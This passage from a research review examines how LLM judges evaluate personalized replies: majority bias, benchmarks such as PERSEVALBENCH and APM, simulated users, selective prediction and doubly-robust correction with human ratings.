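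These losses add up when replies differ in several ways. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) points out that one user can be in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style at once. If 20% of users are in the minority on each of three unrelated qualities, about 49% are in the minority on at least one (1 − 0.8³). A judge that always chose the majority's preference would fully suit only about half of users.

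The example may overstate the harm, though, because a user who prefers B might still be content with A. Participants in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) usually accepted more than one reply to a prompt when allowed to. Asking users which replies are acceptable, as well as which is best, would show how many of the 20 are badly served.

### Replies that ignore the user

*PERSEVALBENCH* (Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues, 2026) used 403 artificial dialogues to test whether judges can recognize a reply that ignores what the user has said. Each dialogue ends with a new request and has two possible replies, one that uses the user's earlier statements properly and one with a single deliberate error. For example, a user who wanted only online options later changes to a hybrid arrangement, and the faulty reply may overlook the change. The judge reads the dialogue and one reply, then decides whether the reply uses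 the user's information appropriately, too little or too much.

Two people did the same task on 100 of the dialogues:

| Judge | Caught too little use (36 replies) | Caught too much use (40 replies) | Wrongly flagged good replies (100 replies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.9% | 70.0% | 26.0% |
| GLM-5 | 58.3% | 60.0% | 9.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 58.3% | 52.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 25.0% | 32.5% | 1.0% |
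| Average of two people | 94.4% | 56.3% | 5.5% |

People caught 34 of the 36 replies that neglected the user, while the best model in the table caught 23. People were no better than the top models at noticing excessive use. Kimi did well on excessive use, but it also wrongly flagged about a quarter of the good replies.

Some of the faulty replies came from a model that saw only the final request, so they are the generic replies a service would give if it ignored its users. On the full benchmark, Kimi, GLM and DeepSeek each caught between 50% and 66% of these replies, and Qwen caught 16%.

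The judges often detected a problem but got its direction wrong. Of the replies that used too little of the user's information, they labelled 26.6% as using too much. A developer who acted on that verdict would make the service less personal when the user needs it to be more personal. Highlighting the relevant parts of the dialogue barely helped, so finding the information isn't the main difficulty.

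When the judges saw both replies together, they picked the good one 89% of the time. When they scored each reply separately, they gave the good one a higher score in only 63% of pairs and tied the two in 36%. Side-by-side comparison is therefore the safer design, but it needs at least one good reply, because the judge will still choose one if both ignore Marta's wish for short answers.

The dialogues are artificial and in English, so the exact rates may differ for real users. Liu, Nayyeri and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.6 but left its separate results out of the public version, and they did not test the strongest models of late 2026.

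### Replies that only sound personal

A judge can also give credit for personalization that never happened. Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *APM*, had one model answer 100 prompts twice, once normally and once with an instruction to write as if it knew the user well. It received no information about any user. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, then scored how personalized the replies were:

| What the judge received about the user | Normal replies | Replies written as if to a familiar user |
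|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.90 | 8.89 |
| A random set of traits | 4.87 | 5.48 |
| A detailed persona | 0.81 | 1.78 |

The pretence raised the score in every row, but by much less when the judge had a description to check against. The judge's rating of the replies' general quality fell from 8.06 to 6.46, so it wasn't simply rewarding better writing. The last row needs some caution because its average of 0.81 is impossible on the stated scale of 1 to 10.

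Spohn and colleagues designed their benchmark to cancel this kind of bias. The judge scores only how strongly a reply shows particular styles, such as being elaborate or casual. A hidden random table determines which styles each simulated user likes or dislikes, and the reward is

reward = Σ (user's preference for a style × judge's score for that style)

Suppose the judge gives an elaborate reply a score of 8 when it deserves 5. Half of the simulated users like elaborate replies (+1) and half dislike them (−1), so the rewards are +8 and −8, which average zero, just as +5 and −5 would. A system that ignores its users therefore averages zero reward, no matter how biased the judge is. Because the users' preferences are invented, the benchmark measures whether a system can learn them, but not whether a judge can predict a real person's taste.

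Judges also overrate personalization compared with people. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) drew facts about users from real conversations and had five models write replies with and without those facts. Human annotators rated 54.6% of the personalized replies no better than the generic ones. All five models, acting as judges, rated the personalized replies higher than people did, and the best judge's ratings correlated with the human ratings at only about 0.37.

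Several of the judges favoured replies that openly mentioned something about the user, such as an interest in machine learning. The human annotators hardly cared about such mentions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked replies down for them. The annotators were not the users themselves, and Zhang and colleagues say that ideally the user should judge.

### When the users are simulated too

Some studies use a judge both to play the users and to score the results. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas, 2026) presents a benchmark for tutoring systems that learn a student's preferred style while tutoring. Students arrive one at a time and ask 24 questions each. For each question, the system shows answers in two of six styles, such as a formal proof or a worked example, and the student clicks on one.

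Every student is a language model, gpt-6-luna, with a written profile. The same model's choices also determine how each answer is rated for that student. The best learning method removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable loss from showing students random pairs of styles.

The simulated students differed from one another, so the model hadn't fallen back on a single default for all of them. Showing everyone the same pair of styles removed only 5% to 22% of the loss, while showing each student their own best fixed pair removed 66% to 76%. But real students with those profiles might differ less than the simulated ones, or in other ways, and there would be no way to tell from the simulation.

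Puech and colleagues repeated the test with a second judge, Jev. The two judges favoured the same answer in about 81% of comparisons, and the same learning method came first with both. This is useful evidence that the method's success doesn't depend on one model's quirks, but much weaker evidence that the method would suit real students, because two judges with the same bias would also agree.

In a check with two of the researchers on 204 comparisons, each judge matched a researcher's guess about the student's choice roughly 73.5% of the time. If their mismatches were unrelated, the judges would agree with each other about 61% of the time (0.735² + 0.265²), but they agreed on 81.4% of the comparisons. Some of that excess probably comes from noise in the human guesses, since the researchers agreed with each other on only 69.6%. The rest could come from a bias that both judges share.

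Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern when five models and three people decided which facts about a user were relevant to a request. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, agreement averaged 0.597 among the models and 0.300 between the models and the people. Agreement among the people was 0.426. Adding more models to a panel may therefore make its verdicts look more reliable than they are.

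Puech and colleagues acknowledge these limits and present their benchmark as a way to test learning algorithms, not as evidence of what students prefer. They also note that the style a student likes may not be the one that teaches best.

### When should a developer rely on the judge?

Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4's certain verdicts were more accurate than its others, which supports using a judge only where it is certain. But those figures are averages over all users. Suppose the judge that always picks A is certain about 60 of the 80 users who prefer A and 5 of the 20 who prefer B. Its accuracy on certain cases is 60/65, or 92%, up from 80% overall. Yet it is still wrong about all 20 users who prefer B, and the developer has now set aside 15 of those cases.

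This is a known risk with other kinds of model. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) shows that dropping uncertain cases usually raises average accuracy but can widen the accuracy gaps between groups. Dropping them can still work well if the model was already equally accurate for every group. The judges described earlier don't meet that condition, since they are less accurate for people who often disagree with the majority.

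What happens to the uncertain cases matters as much as how many there are. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) discusses courts that use a model's advice on sentencing but decide without it when the model is uncertain. Women and people from racialized communities may end up in the uncertain group more often, and whether that harms them depends on how well the court decides alone. Similarly, the 15 users gain if the developer asks them what they want, but not if the service sends them A anyway. The developer will never ask the 5 users about whom the judge is certain but wrong.

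Other researchers argue that a model should not stand in for people from the groups concerned. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) compares four models with 3,200 people across 16 demographic identities. It concludes that models can misrepresent groups and make their members seem more alike than they are, and urges caution wherever identity matters to the task. Occhipinti and colleagues similarly warn about using demographic profiles to estimate a group's judgments, because the profiles often made the estimates worse for minority groups.

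Recruiting people from the group is the right remedy when the developer wants to know what the group thinks. It is less useful for learning what a member who disagrees with the others wants. For example, a panel of electricians would reveal little about whether Marta wants one-sentence answers.

The simplest way to learn a user's preferences is to ask. Users won't answer dozens of questions, so Bose, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning*, developed a way to choose a few informative ones. Their system first learns from complete profiles which preferences tend to occur together; people who want detailed explanations, for instance, often want worked examples too. It then picks the questions whose answers reveal the most about the remaining preferences. Its predictions matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for a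 system trained by reinforcement learning, which also needed at least 2.5 times as many interactions.

The method still has to infer any preferences that users aren't asked about. A user who wants detailed explanations but hates worked examples may be assigned the usual preference for both, so users should be able to see and correct the inferred preferences.

Once the user's criteria are known, a judge can apply them well, as the earlier results for Gemini 3 Flash showed. Ma and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-32B and human annotators using the same criteria favoured opposite replies in only nine of 2,830 pairs. It therefore makes sense for the user to state the criteria and the judge to assess replies against them, with regular checks of whether users like the results.

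### When the verdict should not change

A judge is sometimes right to resist a persona, because a wrong answer to a maths problem is wrong for every reader. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) had small models judge whether solutions to maths, science and reasoning problems matched a reference answer, then gave five of them roles such as "strict", "lenient" or "safety". These roles are styles of judging rather than descriptions of users, but they shouldn't change whether an answer counts as correct either.

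With short verdicts, Qwen3-14B's accuracy varied by 0.08 percentage points across the six roles, and Phi-4's by 0.55. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 86.8% with no role to 76.6% with the lenient role, perhaps because it began to accept reasonable attempts as correct answers. Some judges were less stable when they reasoned at length. For example, Phi-4-mini's accuracy varied by about 1 point with short verdicts and almost 12 with long ones. These figures measure overall accuracy, so they don't reflect changes in individual verdicts that cancelled one another out.

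Descriptions of people can also make a model's factual answers worse. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) reports that ChatGPT-4o was less accurate at predicting the harmful effects of drugs when the prompt described a highly educated or religious person. In *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), models given certain personas declined to answer some questions because of stereotyped assumptions and made more reasoning errors on the questions they answered.

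A developer can separate the two kinds of question by asking whether the user could settle the matter by stating a preference. Marta can decide that an explanation of pancakes is too long for her, but whether the pan was hotter for the second batch doesn't depend on her preferences. A single reply often raises both kinds of question, so the developer could have the judge check the facts without a persona, then give it the persona only to weigh qualities such as length and tone.

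Facts about a person can change the right answer without being matters of taste. The correct dose of a medicine may differ between a child and an adult, and a recipe with peanuts is a bad suggestion for someone with an allergy. The judge should use such facts when they bear on the question and ignore details that don't, such as the reader's religion in a maths problem.

Even on matters of taste, a persona may not justify a different verdict. If a profile gives only age and race, the judge has to guess the person's preferences from those of a group, and the guess may be a stereotype. The judges that rated comments as more offensive when told to answer as a woman would have been closer to women's real ratings if they had ignored the instruction. A stated preference for short answers is different, because the judge can follow it without guessing from a group.

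### Correcting an average with real ratings

Persona-conditioned judges can help estimate what a population thinks if the developer also has some human ratings. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, address the common case in which the human raters don't resemble the intended users. Their method has three parts:

1. A statistical model learns to predict human ratings from the rater's characteristics, the text and the judge's persona-conditioned rating.
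2. A second model gives each human rating a weight, so that raters who are rarer in the sample than among the intended users count for more. The weights also allow for people who drop out before rating.
3. The estimate is the average prediction for the intended users plus a correction based on the prediction errors for the human raters:

estimate = average prediction + average of [weight × (human rating − prediction)]

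Suppose that half of a service's users are young and half are old, and that 90% of the young and 50% of the old are satisfied. The true average is 70%. The human raters are 80% young, so their plain average is 82%, and the prediction model wrongly expects 95% satisfaction in both groups:

| Raters | Share of raters | Weight | Satisfied minus predicted | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.8 | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | −5 points | −2.5 points |
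| Old | 0.2 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 | −45 points | −22.5 points |

The correction is −25 points, and 95 − 25 gives the true 70%. Here the right weights made up for bad predictions. Good predictions can also make up for bad weights, because the errors then average zero within each group, so there is nothing to correct. This is why the method is called doubly robust. It can still fail if both the predictions and the weights are poor.

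Guerdan and colleagues' 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 86% of the time on a dataset of human safety ratings, compared with 40% for the best earlier method and 0% for persona-conditioned ratings alone. On PRISM conversations the figure was 93%, but GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings. In most of these tests, the researchers created the persona-conditioned ratings artificially by adding controlled errors to the original ratings.

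The method assumes that paid raters and real users with the same recorded characteristics would rate the same text alike. If older crowd workers are more comfortable with technology than the service's older users, the weights won't correct for that unless the data include it.

The method also doesn't correct individual verdicts. In the example, it shows that 30% of users are dissatisfied, and with enough ratings it could show that most of them are old, but it can't identify which users are dissatisfied. If the judge also chooses the replies, every user will receive the same reply as before.

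### What an evaluation report should disclose

Readers can assess a persona-conditioned judge only if the developer reports more than its average accuracy. The report should state:

- what the persona contained, the exact prompt, and how many verdicts changed when the persona was added, compared with how many changed when the same prompt ran twice;
- who supplied the correct answers: the users themselves, other people guessing on their behalf, or a model, and whether that model also wrote or selected the replies;
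- accuracy for users who disagree with the judge's default and, separately, for those who disagree with the majority, with the number of cases in each group;
- how many uncertain cases the developer left out, which users they came from, and what those users received instead;
- which qualities the judge should put first and how it should resolve conflicts between them, as Cao and colleagues recommend;
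- how many verdicts changed with the persona on questions that have one correct answer;
- whether the results describe a population, a group or individual users, and which models' results are missing.
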